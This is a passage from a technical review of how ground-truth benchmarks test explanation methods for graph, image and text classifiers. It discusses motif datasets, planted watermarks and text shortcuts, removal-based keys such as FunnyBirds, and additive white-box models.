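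ShapeGGen also supplies separate answer keys for nodes, edges and features. Each node has 11 numerical features, of which four correlate with its label and seven are noise. Users can test which conditions cause an explainer to fail by changing the motif, the graph's size, how similar linked nodes are and how strongly a protected attribute such as gender correlates with the label. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, explanations were much more faithful when the motifs were triangles than when they were houses. SubgraphX did best on average across the generated datasets, but according to Chaszczewicz, gradient-based methods did best on three real ones.

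Agarwal and colleagues' claim that the generator's keys are unique and avoid the pitfalls that Faber and the others described seems too strong. The informative features correlate with the label, so a network could rely heavily on them and count houses badly. The node key, as the paper defines it, also covers every motif within the network's reach (three steps in the basic version), but only motifs that touch the immediate neighbourhood affect the label. A GNN that had learned the labelling rule exactly could therefore ignore part of the key.

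### A second rule for the same labels

The clearest evidence against the older benchmarks is that a network can label every BA-2Motifs graph correctly without using the motif's location or shape. A typical graph has 25 nodes, with 25 edges if it contains a ring and 26 if it contains a house, which is a five-node ring with one extra edge across it. The network can therefore tell the two classes apart by the average number of edges per node (the average degree), which is 2.00 for graphs with rings and 2.08 for graphs with houses.

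Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found this second rule in three of the four synthetic datasets they examined. In BA2grid, where one class has a three-by-three grid and the other has no motif, the average degree is at most 1.93 in one class and at least 2.20 in the other. In GridHouse, where one class contains both a grid and a house and the other contains only one, the ranges are closer but still don't overlap. In HouseColors, the exception, the label depends on whether the houses are green or blue, and both classes have the same range of average degrees. This shows that a dataset can be designed to avoid the second rule.

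Fontanesi and colleagues also asked which rule trained networks use. They trained three kinds of GNN on each dataset, and all three classified every graph correctly. Two, GIN and GC, are convolutional networks with a separate trained layer for each round of message passing. The third, GESN, applies one layer repeatedly and leaves its internal weights untrained. They then scored explanations of each network against the motif and against a second key, the nodes with more than three neighbours. One explanation method, CAM, scores each node by its contribution to the final output. The AUROC scores for BA-2Motifs were as follows:

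| Network | Integrated Gradients, motif key | Integrated Gradients, degree key | CAM, motif key | CAM, degree key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.0 | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| GIN | 1.0 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree rule and that the two convolutional networks learned the motifs. The evidence is good for GESN, because both explainers match the degree key perfectly, and fairly good for GIN on this dataset. But for GC, both explainers match the degree key better than the motif key, so the table does not support their conclusion about that network.

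The reasoning is also partly circular. Fontanesi and colleagues use explainers to discover what the networks learned, then warn that the wrong key can make explainers look bad. They suspect that Integrated Gradients favours nodes with many neighbours when the nodes carry no meaningful features, which would raise its scores on the degree key whatever the network was doing. They also set GNNExplainer aside as unreliable because it scored close to random explanations, but those scores came from the motif key, which they consider the wrong key for GESN.

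The degree key is also only a stand-in. Every edge contributes equally to an average, so a network that relied on the average degree would have used all the edges, including those between nodes with few neighbours. A good explanation would be "this graph has 26 edges rather than 25", which no selection of nodes can express. None of this affects the main finding, because the degrees alone establish that the second rule exists, without any explainer.

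### Nitro groups in MUTAG

MUTAG's answer key comes from chemistry rather than from a generator, which should make it more realistic. Müller and colleagues found that the usual key of NO2 and NH2 groups cannot work for MUTAG, because all 188 molecules are nitroaromatic compounds and so contain an NO2 group. A classifier therefore cannot use the presence of NO2 to tell which molecules are mutagenic.

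The mistake appears to stem partly from a confusion of names. According to Müller and colleagues, several papers use the larger Mutagenicity dataset but call it MUTAG, including those that introduced GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. The usual answer key is reasonable for Mutagenicity, but anyone who applies it to the 188 molecules in MUTAG will penalize explainers for failing to highlight something that cannot separate the classes.

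DT+GNN found a rule for MUTAG that doesn't use nitrogen. It counts the atoms that have three neighbours, none of them a terminal oxygen atom, and labels a molecule mutagenic if there are at least four. The rule is 89 percent accurate, about as good as an ordinary GNN. Müller and colleagues do not claim that it is chemically meaningful, and it may simply reflect the fact that larger ring systems are more often mutagenic. An explainer that described this network accurately would score badly against the NO2 answer key.

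NO2 may well contribute to mutagenicity in every molecule that has it. But a chemist wants to know how mutagenic molecules differ from harmless ones in general, while a classifier trained on MUTAG only has to learn how the two classes differ among the dataset's 188 molecules. An answer key can therefore be chemically correct without giving a reason for the labels in the dataset. To check whether a group is such a reason, researchers need to count how often it occurs in each class.

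### Marked words and outlined objects

For text and images, the answer key usually comes from human annotators. ERASER, a collection of language datasets, includes passages that annotators marked as support for the correct label. In a film review, these might be the words "superb acting". But annotators who have marked enough to justify the label have no reason to mark every other word that supports it, and a classifier may have used those unmarked words.

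For images, the answer key is typically an outline of the object. The explainer produces a saliency map, which gives each pixel an importance score. Researchers usually convert the map into a yes-or-no mask and measure how well it matches the outline. According to *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), this procedure is meant to stand in for human evaluation, which makes it closer to a test of plausibility than of accuracy. An outline of the whole object can also be too large. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), which reports such scores for its own explainer, acknowledges that a classifier may need only the face to recognize a person. An explainer that highlighted just the face would then be right about the model but score lower for leaving out the body.

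Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps for chest X-rays with outlines drawn by radiologists, found a poor match, and concluded that doctors cannot rely on such maps. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, reply that the networks may be at fault. If a network bases its diagnosis on something outside the outline, the map should highlight it.

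One group of researchers tested how much a benchmark score depends on the network by keeping the explainer fixed and changing the network. They trained an image classifier to recognize lung and chest conditions and explained it with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image. They then fine-tuned two copies of the classifier on X-rays with outlines. The training rewarded the first copy for heat maps that matched the outline and the second for heat maps that fell outside it. For one condition, enlarged cardiomediastinum, the original network had an AUC of 0.83, and both copies reached 0.87. But the hit rate, which is how often the hottest point of the map lies within the outline, was 0.36 for the original, 0.93 for the first copy and 0.00 for the second. Judged by hit rate alone, Grad-CAM would look excellent on the first copy and useless on the second.

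Baniecki and colleagues conclude that comparing explanations with human outlines primarily evaluates the model rather than the explainer. The experiment supports only their weaker claim, that the comparison evaluates the two together. The fine-tuning acted directly on the heat maps, so the second copy may have learned to diagnose from outside the outline, or it may still diagnose as it did before and have learned only to produce a misleading map. The similar AUCs are compatible with either. If the map was misleading, Grad-CAM's low score was correct.

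This example is also more dramatic than the rest of their results. They repeated the procedure with three network designs and four other explainers, with and without pre-training on medical images. This time they took as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the outline contained and measured the share that lay within it. The difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning reached 0.24 in one case but was below 0.1 in 19 of the 23 combinations they report. They also trained each network only once, so chance may account for some of the variation. Even so, a low score against a radiologist's outline is weak evidence against an explainer unless someone has shown that the network relies on the same areas as radiologists.

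### The case for planted keys

Planted keys have advantages over these human ones. They cost almost nothing, come with as many graphs as anyone wants to generate, and need no annotators, who might disagree or leave something out. The designer can also vary one property at a time, as ShapeGGen's users can, which is impossible with a fixed collection of molecules or X-rays.

There is also some evidence that networks use the planted motifs, at least roughly. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explainers on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a variant of MUTAG, both by comparing their explanations with the answer key and by measuring whether the parts they named were necessary and sufficient for the network's output. The explainers ranked in similar orders on the two scores, which would be surprising if the networks ignored the motifs entirely. But the correlation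 doesn't show that the whole motif is the right answer. If a network used only part of each motif, as DT+GNN did on Tree-Cycles, an explainer that found this part would still tend to do well on both scores.

Researchers can also score the answer key with a test of the network's behaviour. *GInX-Eval* (2023) scores the key alongside the explainers, a random explanation and an inverted key that marks everything except the true motif as important. If the key scores no better than its inverse, either the key or the test is faulty, and researchers should find out which before concluding that an explainer is wrong.

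A planted key is most useful for exposing gross failures by explainers on a network that demonstrably needs the motif. Fontanesi and colleagues' results for GIN on BA-2Motifs come close to this case. Integrated Gradients, which works from the network's own calculations, recovered the motif perfectly. That would be hard to explain if GIN did not depend on the motif, especially as the same scores fit the degree key worse than chance. GNNExplainer scored 0.704 on the same network and graphs, and the default-class and redundancy objections don't easily account for its lower score. Comparing explainers on one network is more informative than comparing their averages across several, because the network's reason is then the same for all of them.

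The design can give misleading scores when a network has learned something other than what its developers intended, which is when accurate explanations matter most. An explainer that ignored the network and returned the house or the ring in every BA-2Motifs graph would get a perfect score for all three of Fontanesi's networks, including GESN, which apparently relied on the average degree. An explainer that correctly reported GESN's reason would score lower. Telling the two explainers apart requires networks that give the same labels for different reasons, and independent evidence of each network's reason.

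## Experiments that verify which reason the model uses

A planted cue determines the correct label, but a network may get the label right in some other way, as DT+GNN did with several graph motifs. Researchers can use two kinds of experiment that aim to identify what a particular network uses, so that they can check explanations against that. In label reassignment, they change the labels so that no model could perform well without the cue, then treat high test accuracy as evidence that the model uses it. In an intervention, they alter the cue, leave the rest of the input unchanged and observe the output.

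### Label reassignment

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) begins with an imaginary set of X-rays. Those from a specialized cancer centre carry a small timestamp, and those from a general hospital don't. Cancer is more common at the centre, so the timestamp predicts the diagnosis. A network trained on these images may use the timestamp, the medical signs or both, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

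Zhou and colleagues remove this ambiguity by weakening the link between the original image and the label. They keep each image's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then add a watermark that depends on the new label. Without the watermark, a two-class model's expected accuracy cannot exceed *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger.

Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the test set has 1,000 X-rays. The new labels are then random, so a network that relied only on medical signs would be right about 500 times. If a network is right 950 times, it must be using the watermark. Even with 20 images, the chance of getting at least 19 right by guessing is about 1 in 50,000. If *r* is 0.8, medical signs alone could give 800 correct answers. A score of 950 would still show that the network used the watermark, but it might be using the medical signs as well.

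Even when *r* is 0.5, a network with 95 percent accuracy may still rely on other features for some images. If it used the watermark on 900 of 1,000 images and ignored it on the other 100, it would get about half of those 100 right, for a total of about 950.

The regions counted as correct must include every place where the cue could have been. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can label an image negative because its top edge is empty. An explanation that highlights the empty edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as correct all the regions that any version of the cue would have changed.

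Zhou and colleagues also question the ground truth used in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, whose bird-and-dog classifier did well on backgrounds alone. They found that a model trained on the same dataset could also do well on the animals alone, so an explanation that highlighted the bird may have been partly right. They add that a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows the outline of a dog.

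### Watermarks, blurs and beer reviews

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and trained 100 image classifiers, each on a pair of species that are easy to confuse. They assigned the labels at random and altered only the images with a positive label. The alteration was a blur around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. Seventy of the classifiers reached a test accuracy above 95 percent, so an accurate explanation of their predictions should have placed nearly all of the importance inside the altered region.

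None of the five explainers achieved this consistently. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, did best. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. When the region covered 40 percent of the image, SHAP gave it 69 percent of the total importance on average, compared with the 40 percent expected from a random map. The explainers often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, so they could mislead users about the reason for a negative label.

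Most methods also failed to give the region more importance as a network's accuracy rose during training, even though higher accuracy required more use of the cue. SHAP on watermarks was the clearest exception. It also worked better on large watermarks than on small ones, although users need the most help with cues that are hard to see.

Zhou and colleagues then varied *r* from 0.5 to 1, so that the original image became informative again. They used Shapley values to calculate how much importance the cue should get. For a perfect classifier with *r* at 0.8, the cue alone raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Adding the cue after the original image raises accuracy from at most 0.8 to 1, a gain of at least 0.2. The average of the two gains is at least 0.35 out of a total of 0.5, so the cue's share is at least 70 percent. In general, the cue's minimum share is 1.5 − *r*. Many of the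 importance maps fell outside this range. This is weaker evidence against them than the results for random labels, because the calculation divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas an explainer divides up the output for one image.

Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes when a network combines the words of a text. They assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the network could only reach its accuracy of over 97 percent by using these articles. Yet the articles received 8.6 percent of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words.

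In a variant, the articles in only one half of each review matched the label. One network concentrated its attention on exactly those articles, but the pattern did not persist when Zhou and colleagues trained the same design ten more times. This may be partly because the network mixes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention, so a high weight on "beer" could reflect information from the article before it. If so, attention would still be a poor guide to which words the network used.

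They had more success with rationale models, in which one component selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone. The selection is part of the model, so it is not a post-hoc explanation. When all the articles matched the label, most of the selections were nearly perfect. When only half did, the models still selected almost only articles, but some of these came from the half that carried no information.

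### Shortcuts planted in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted cues in ordinary text datasets without randomizing the original labels. They added synthetic examples amounting to 20 percent of the original data. Each was a real text with one or two new tokens (words or pieces of words) inserted and a label that depended only on those tokens. In the simplest shortcut, a single token determined the label. In another, the token did so only if another, contextual token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

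The researchers then tested the models on a set made entirely of synthetic examples, where a model trained on the mixed data should be almost perfect and one trained on the original data should do no better than chance. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, accuracy after training on the mixed data was at least 99.7 percent for BERT, a language model from 2018, and 99.8 percent for an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word. The models trained on the original data all scored 50 percent, which is chance. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts.

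Bastings and colleagues measured precision over the top-ranked tokens, counting as many tokens as the shortcut contained. The ranges below cover two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 |
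| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A gradient gives many numbers for each token, one for each dimension of the token's internal representation, and the researcher has to combine them into one score. On BERT, treating the numbers as a vector and taking its length finds nearly every shortcut token, while averaging them misses more than half. Averaging may do badly because positive and negative numbers cancel. Bastings and colleagues think the choice of how to combine the numbers explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues recovered single planted tokens only 12 to 13 percent of the time.

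The other rows also depend on settings. The Integrated Gradients scores use a starting point of masked or unknown tokens, and on BERT a starting point of zeros usually did worse. LIME hides random sets of tokens and fits a simple surrogate to the model's responses. Its scores here come from 3,000 such variations of each text, and using only 100 gave worse results, especially on long texts.

No method was best on both networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input scored perfectly on the LSTM's single-token shortcuts but poorly on BERT's, so a developer who tested it only on the LSTM would have made a bad choice for BERT. The scores come from one training run per model, but these differences are probably too large to be due to chance.

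The two checks are less conclusive for the two-token shortcuts. Every example in the synthetic test set contains both tokens, so a network that ignored the contextual token would still classify every example correctly. Bastings and colleagues tried to discourage this by inserting lone tokens into ordinary training texts without changing the labels, but neither check shows whether it worked. If a network used only one of the tokens, an explainer that ranked just that token highly would be correct but would get a precision of 0.5. This might account for some of the LSTM's scores around 0.5. Changing one token at a time would show whether the network used both. To test language models that explain their own answers, researchers make this kind of change by adding hints to the prompts.

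### Biases planted in graphs

In graph experiments, the accuracy argument sometimes gives an unexpected result. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called MixMotif to test whether explainers can expose a bias. Each graph has a motif (a cycle, house or grid) attached to a base (a tree, ladder or wheel), and the motif determines the label. In the clean version, each motif is equally likely to be attached to any base. In the biased version, 80 percent of cycles are attached to trees, 80 percent of houses to ladders and 80 percent of grids to wheels.

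The researchers trained one GNN on each version. The clean GNN was about 98 percent accurate on both kinds of test data. The biased GNN was 99.4 percent accurate on biased graphs but only 76.5 percent accurate on clean ones, so it must have been using the base to some extent. Zhao and colleagues then explained both GNNs with PGExplainer and with a modified version of it, which also requires the explanation to produce internal representations like those of the full graph. They measured how well each explanation matched the motif:

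| Explainer | AUROC, clean GNN | AUROC, biased GNN |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| Modified PGExplainer | 0.795 | 0.266 |

PGExplainer highlighted the motif slightly more in the biased GNN, although that GNN depended on it less. Zhao and colleagues rightly point out that this is a bad sign for PGExplainer. They also conclude that the modified version is more faithful because its score fell. That is harder to accept because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows the true explanation for the biased GNN.

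The biased GNN's accuracy indicates that it used the motif a good deal, since the base alone would allow only 80 percent accuracy on biased graphs and 33 percent on clean ones. An AUROC of 0.266 means that the modified explainer usually ranked motif edges below base edges. This ranking may exaggerate the bias. Replacing the base while keeping the motif fixed, and measuring the change in output, would show how much the GNN depended on each.

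*BAGEL* checks whether its planted cues change individual predictions. It takes papers in a citation network that a GNN has misclassified, links each one to ten papers from the training data that share its correct label, and retrains the GNN. If the GNN now classifies a paper correctly, *BAGEL* treats the ten added links as the reason and tests whether explainers find them. On the Cora dataset, 79 of 88 misclassified papers were classified correctly after retraining with one type of GNN, and 85 of 86 with another. GNNExplainer found 84 and 88 percent of the added links in these two cases. Its precision was 0.42 and 0.44, but it could not have exceeded 0.5, because the explanation contained 20 nodes and only ten could be correct.

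A switch is good evidence that the links mattered as a group, but it doesn't show that the GNN used all ten. Retraining also changes the whole network, including its response to links that the researchers added elsewhere. Deleting a paper's added links from the input, without retraining again, would be a more direct test. *BAGEL* recommends care with this measure because planting a cue that changes a model's decision is not always easy.

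### Removing parts of a bird

Researchers can use interventions to find which features a model relies on, and then check explanations against them, without knowing in advance what the model has learned. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) did this with FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe and extend. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body. The parts vary in shape and colour, and particular combinations define 50 classes. Because a computer draws the images, researchers can remove a beak and show exactly the background that it covered. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution.

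The importance of part *j* is the model's score for the whole input minus its score without that part:

*g*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *j*)

Suppose a classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 0.90 for the complete bird, 0.35 without the beak and 0.85 without the tail. Each part's importance is the drop in probability when it is removed, which is 0.55 for the beak and 0.05 for the tail. These numbers describe the classifier even if its chosen class is wrong, whereas label reassignment works only for a model that performs well.

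In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the same idea to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable classes. They turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre. For tables, they generated rows of three numbers between 0 and 1 and labelled each row by whether a weighted sum of sines exceeded 0.6. The models' classification F1 scores were 0.89 on silhouettes, 0.63 on time series and 0.98 on tables.

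They tested nine explainers, including two versions of T-SHAP, which adapts SHAP to time series. The scores below measure how similar each explainer's importance scores are to the answer key. Each score is calculated by scaling both sets of importance scores so that each set adds up to 1, then adding up the smaller of the two values for each feature. A perfect match scores 1.

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
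|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (ROI) | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP (Window) | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

Only Gradient on tables came close to the key. KernelSHAP's 0.007 on time series may be due partly to its settings, which treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. On silhouettes, the ranking depends on the measure. LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest AUC, at 0.932, while Gradient's AUC is exactly 0.5, no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divided the image into segments, which separated the bird from the background, but then failed to identify the parts that mattered.

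The silhouette key is also coarse. It gives every pixel in a wing the same importance, even if the network recognizes the wing by its tip. An outline of a whole object has the same limitation.

### The choice of intervention

Gradient probably scored near-perfectly on tables largely because of how the researchers defined importance there. They lowered a feature by one of 100 steps, for example from 0.50 to 0.49, rather than removing it. A gradient also measures the effect of a very small change, so Gradient's scores and the answer key were almost the same quantity.

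A different intervention can give a different answer for the same model. The label in the table experiment is positive if

0.5 sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*₂/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*₃/2) > 0.6.

For a row with *x*₁ = 1 and the other two features at 0.5, the sum is 0.765 and the label is positive. Lowering *x*₁ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat at its peak. Lowering *x*₂ by one step reduces it by 0.0028, about 45 times as much. Setting *x*₁ to zero, however, reduces the sum to 0.265 and reverses the label, while setting *x*₂ to zero reduces the sum only to 0.588, just below the threshold. If the network has learned this rule closely, the one-step key makes *x*₂ the most important feature and gives *x*₁ almost no importance. An explainer that compares the row with a row of zeros, as Integrated Gradients did here, should rank *x*₁ first.

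Both rankings are true of the network, but one describes the effect of a small change in a feature and the other describes how much the network depends on the feature's whole value. Someone who asks why the network gave a positive label probably wants the second, so the low scores of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on tabular data are not good evidence that those methods are inaccurate.

Removing one part at a time also misses backups and combinations, a weakness the key shares with fidelity tests. Suppose a bird has a curved beak and a forked tail. If either feature is enough for the classifier, the key gives each an importance of 0. If the classifier needs both, each gets an importance of 1. Shapley values avoid the zeros but give each feature 0.5 in both cases, so they don't distinguish the two classifiers.

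FunnyBirds is small enough to solve this problem by testing every combination of parts. Each of the six parts can be present or absent, which gives 64 combinations, and the training data include birds with several parts missing. A researcher could record the model's score for all 64 versions of a bird and check explanations against the complete list. This would reveal interactions between parts, and parts the model uses as backups, that removing one part at a time misses. The method would be impractical for an X-ray with thousands of pixels, and even for the birds it would treat each part as indivisible.

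A removal key also favours explainers that work by removal. An explainer that applied the formula for *g*ⱼ would get a perfect score, even on the bird with two sufficient parts, where it would rate both as unimportant. The formula is Fidelity+ for an explanation of a single part. FunnyBirds improves on the usual fidelity test because its parts are meaningful and its model has learned from incomplete birds, but its answer key is still a fidelity measurement. An explainer that scored well on both this key and Fidelity+ would therefore be weak evidence that fidelity tracks accuracy in general.

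Label reassignment doesn't favour removal methods in this way, because its key comes from the accuracy a model could reach without the cue. However, it locates the cue without showing how the model uses it. If a network recognized a watermark by its first letter, any explanation inside the watermark's region would match the key, even one that highlighted only the last letter.

### Whether rankings carry over to natural data

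The best explainer in one of these experiments is often not the best in another. Gradient was nearly perfect on the 2026 tables, but its AUC on the silhouettes was no better than chance. SHAP's success depended on whether the cue was a watermark, and the best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM on two-token shortcuts. A general ranking of explainers would therefore be of little use to someone choosing one for a natural dataset.

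Natural cues may also be harder to find. A new token that always determines the label is an unusually clear signal, whereas a hospital's images might differ slightly in contrast, sharpness and cropping at once. *AttributionLab* (2023), which evaluates feature attributions in a fully synthetic setting, acknowledges that such settings may seem primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them, but defends them as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before deployment. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise see their framework as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

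Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before explaining the model they care about, developers train other models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their chosen explainer finds it. With X-rays, developers could reassign the labels of their own images, add a faint watermark, and train the same type of network on the modified images. This keeps the architecture and most of the image content the same, which removes two of the main reasons rankings change.

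A failed dry run is more informative than a successful one. If an explainer misses a watermark that determines every label, developers have little reason to trust it to find a subtler cue in the same kind of network. An explainer that finds the watermark may still miss a difference in contrast. Bastings and colleagues' results support testing several kinds of cue, since methods that found every single-token cue often missed one token of a two-token cue. Even then, the dry run uses a network trained for the test, and the network that needs explaining may use a cue that nobody planted.

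## Models whose computation is known by construction

An experiment can show that a network uses a watermark without showing how. Researchers who write the model themselves know how it works. They choose a formula, a rule or a short program, present it as if it were an ordinary trained model, and check whether an explainer recovers it. They can then compare the explanation with the model rationale directly, without having to infer that rationale from test accuracy. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, call this a white-box check and prefer it to planted patterns for that reason.

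The written function must be the model itself, not just the source of the labels. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a small network, trained on synthetic data, whose behaviour disagrees with the importance scores supplied with the data. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) trains tree-based models on three synthetic datasets and compares explanations with a fixed list of importances, such as 4, 2, 1 and 0 for the four features of one dataset. SHAP's correctness scores were between 0.08 and 0.32. These scores are weak evidence about SHAP, because the trees may have learned a different function and because a feature's importance can differ from row to row, as in the sine example.

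### Rules and formulas

Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generates transparent classifiers whose reason for each decision is known by design. For example, if a classifier refuses a loan when the applicant earns less than 20,000 and has missed a payment, an explanation of the refusal can be checked against those two conditions. Guidotti prefers this check to measuring fidelity because an explanation, such as a surrogate model, can reach the same decision as the classifier for different reasons.

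*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) tests how often five algorithms return the exact rule behind a classifier. It uses 1,000 synthetic classifiers, with rules of two, four, six or eight components. An algorithm can return the exact rule, a rule with redundant components, or a rule that misses at least one component. GeneticRule always found the exact rule when the rules were short, but when they had eight components, 11 percent of its answers missed at least one. That failure rate is worrying because these classifiers are much simpler than the ones people want explained. For real classifiers, the paper uses other categories because nobody knows the correct rules.

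Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that rule-based classifiers can test only explanation methods that work from inputs and outputs, without access to a trained model's internals. Integrated Gradients, for example, needs a gradient, and a rule that switches abruptly from "grant" to "refuse" doesn't have a useful one.

To test importance scores, Guidotti used formulas as the models and took the gradient with respect to each feature as its true importance. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, object that a gradient can have the opposite sign from a feature's contribution. When *x* is 1, for example, the term e^(−*x*) adds 0.37 to a formula's output, but its gradient is −0.37. An explainer that correctly reported a positive contribution would be marked wrong.

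### Models that add up separate effects

Carmichael and Scheirer's own models are sums:

*F*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x*) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*)

Each term uses only some of the features, and its value is its contribution to the output. The terms can be complicated. One example is the model *x*₁ + e^(*x*₄) + log(*x*₁*x*₄) + *x*₄/*x*₁, which also receives two features it never uses.

When a term combines two features, neither feature has a single true contribution. Suppose *F* = *x*₁*x*₂ + 3*x*₃, with *x*₁ = 2, *x*₂ = 3 and *x*₃ = 1. The terms contribute 6 and 3. Suppose also that an explainer gives *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ scores of 4, 2 and 3. It has no score for the product, so Carmichael and Scheirer add its scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ and compare the total with 6. This is fair but lenient, because scores of 6 and 0, or of 100 and −94, would also match.

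In the extreme case, an explainer could get a perfect match by assigning the whole output to one group containing every feature, which is the whole-input problem again. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how closely the explainer's feature groups overlap with the model's, using an average of Jaccard indices.

The explainers' scores also need converting before anyone can compare them with the features' true contributions. If a linear model multiplies a feature by 2 and the feature's value is 5, its contribution is 10. If the feature's average is 4, SHAP reports 2 × (5 − 4) = 2, because it measures contributions relative to the average. Some earlier studies compared SHAP's scores directly with the model's coefficients, which would have penalized SHAP for using a different convention. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average contribution back to SHAP's scores.

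They tested five explainers on 2,000 random formulas: LIME; SHAP; PDP, which averages the model's output over the data for each value of a feature; MAPLE, which uses a tree-based model to fit a local linear model; and SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for features that depend on each other. SHAP produced an explanation for 91 percent of the formulas, PDP for 82 percent, MAPLE for 80 percent, SHAPR for 40 percent and LIME for 39 percent. These figures count every explanation produced, however inaccurate. The study reports average distances from the true contributions, but not how often an explainer recovered them exactly.

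SHAP's explanations were the most accurate on average, and every explainer's errors grew as the formulas gained features and interactions. LIME seemed to improve on formulas with more features only because it produced no explanations for the harder ones.

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data. Some were generalized additive models (GAMs), which fit a smooth curve for each effect, and others were sums of small neural networks that each received only certain features. The separate outputs are the true contributions against which explanations are checked, so nobody has to understand the inside of each small network. The errors below are cosine distances, where 0 means the explainer's contributions are in the right proportions, 1 means they are unrelated to the true ones, and 2 means they are exactly reversed.

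| Dataset | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO (home loans) | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
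| FICO (home loans) | Neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST (digits) | Image network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's success doesn't show that Shapley values are a good definition of importance. Exact Shapley values must match the key for every model of this kind, once the evaluator has added the averages back and grouped the interacting features. This is because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values of its terms, and the values for each term add up to that term's output minus its average. The study therefore measures how much accuracy SHAP loses by approximating Shapley values. The approximation probably explains SHAP's larger errors on formulas with many features. Gradient's near-perfect score on Miró-Nicolau's tables had a similar cause to SHAP's success here.

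One network trained on the Boston data used a feature derived from the proportion of Black residents in each area. SHAP recovered the feature's effect with a small error, while LIME recovered little more than the effect's average. MAPLE failed to detect the effect at all, so someone who used it to check the network for racial bias would have missed the network's use of this feature.

An explainer's contributions add up to a prediction, so Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the explainers that best reproduced a model's output had the most accurate contributions. The rank correlation between these two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the seven models. Each correlation is based on only four or five explainers, so the individual values are unreliable, but reproducing the output clearly didn't guarantee accurate contributions.

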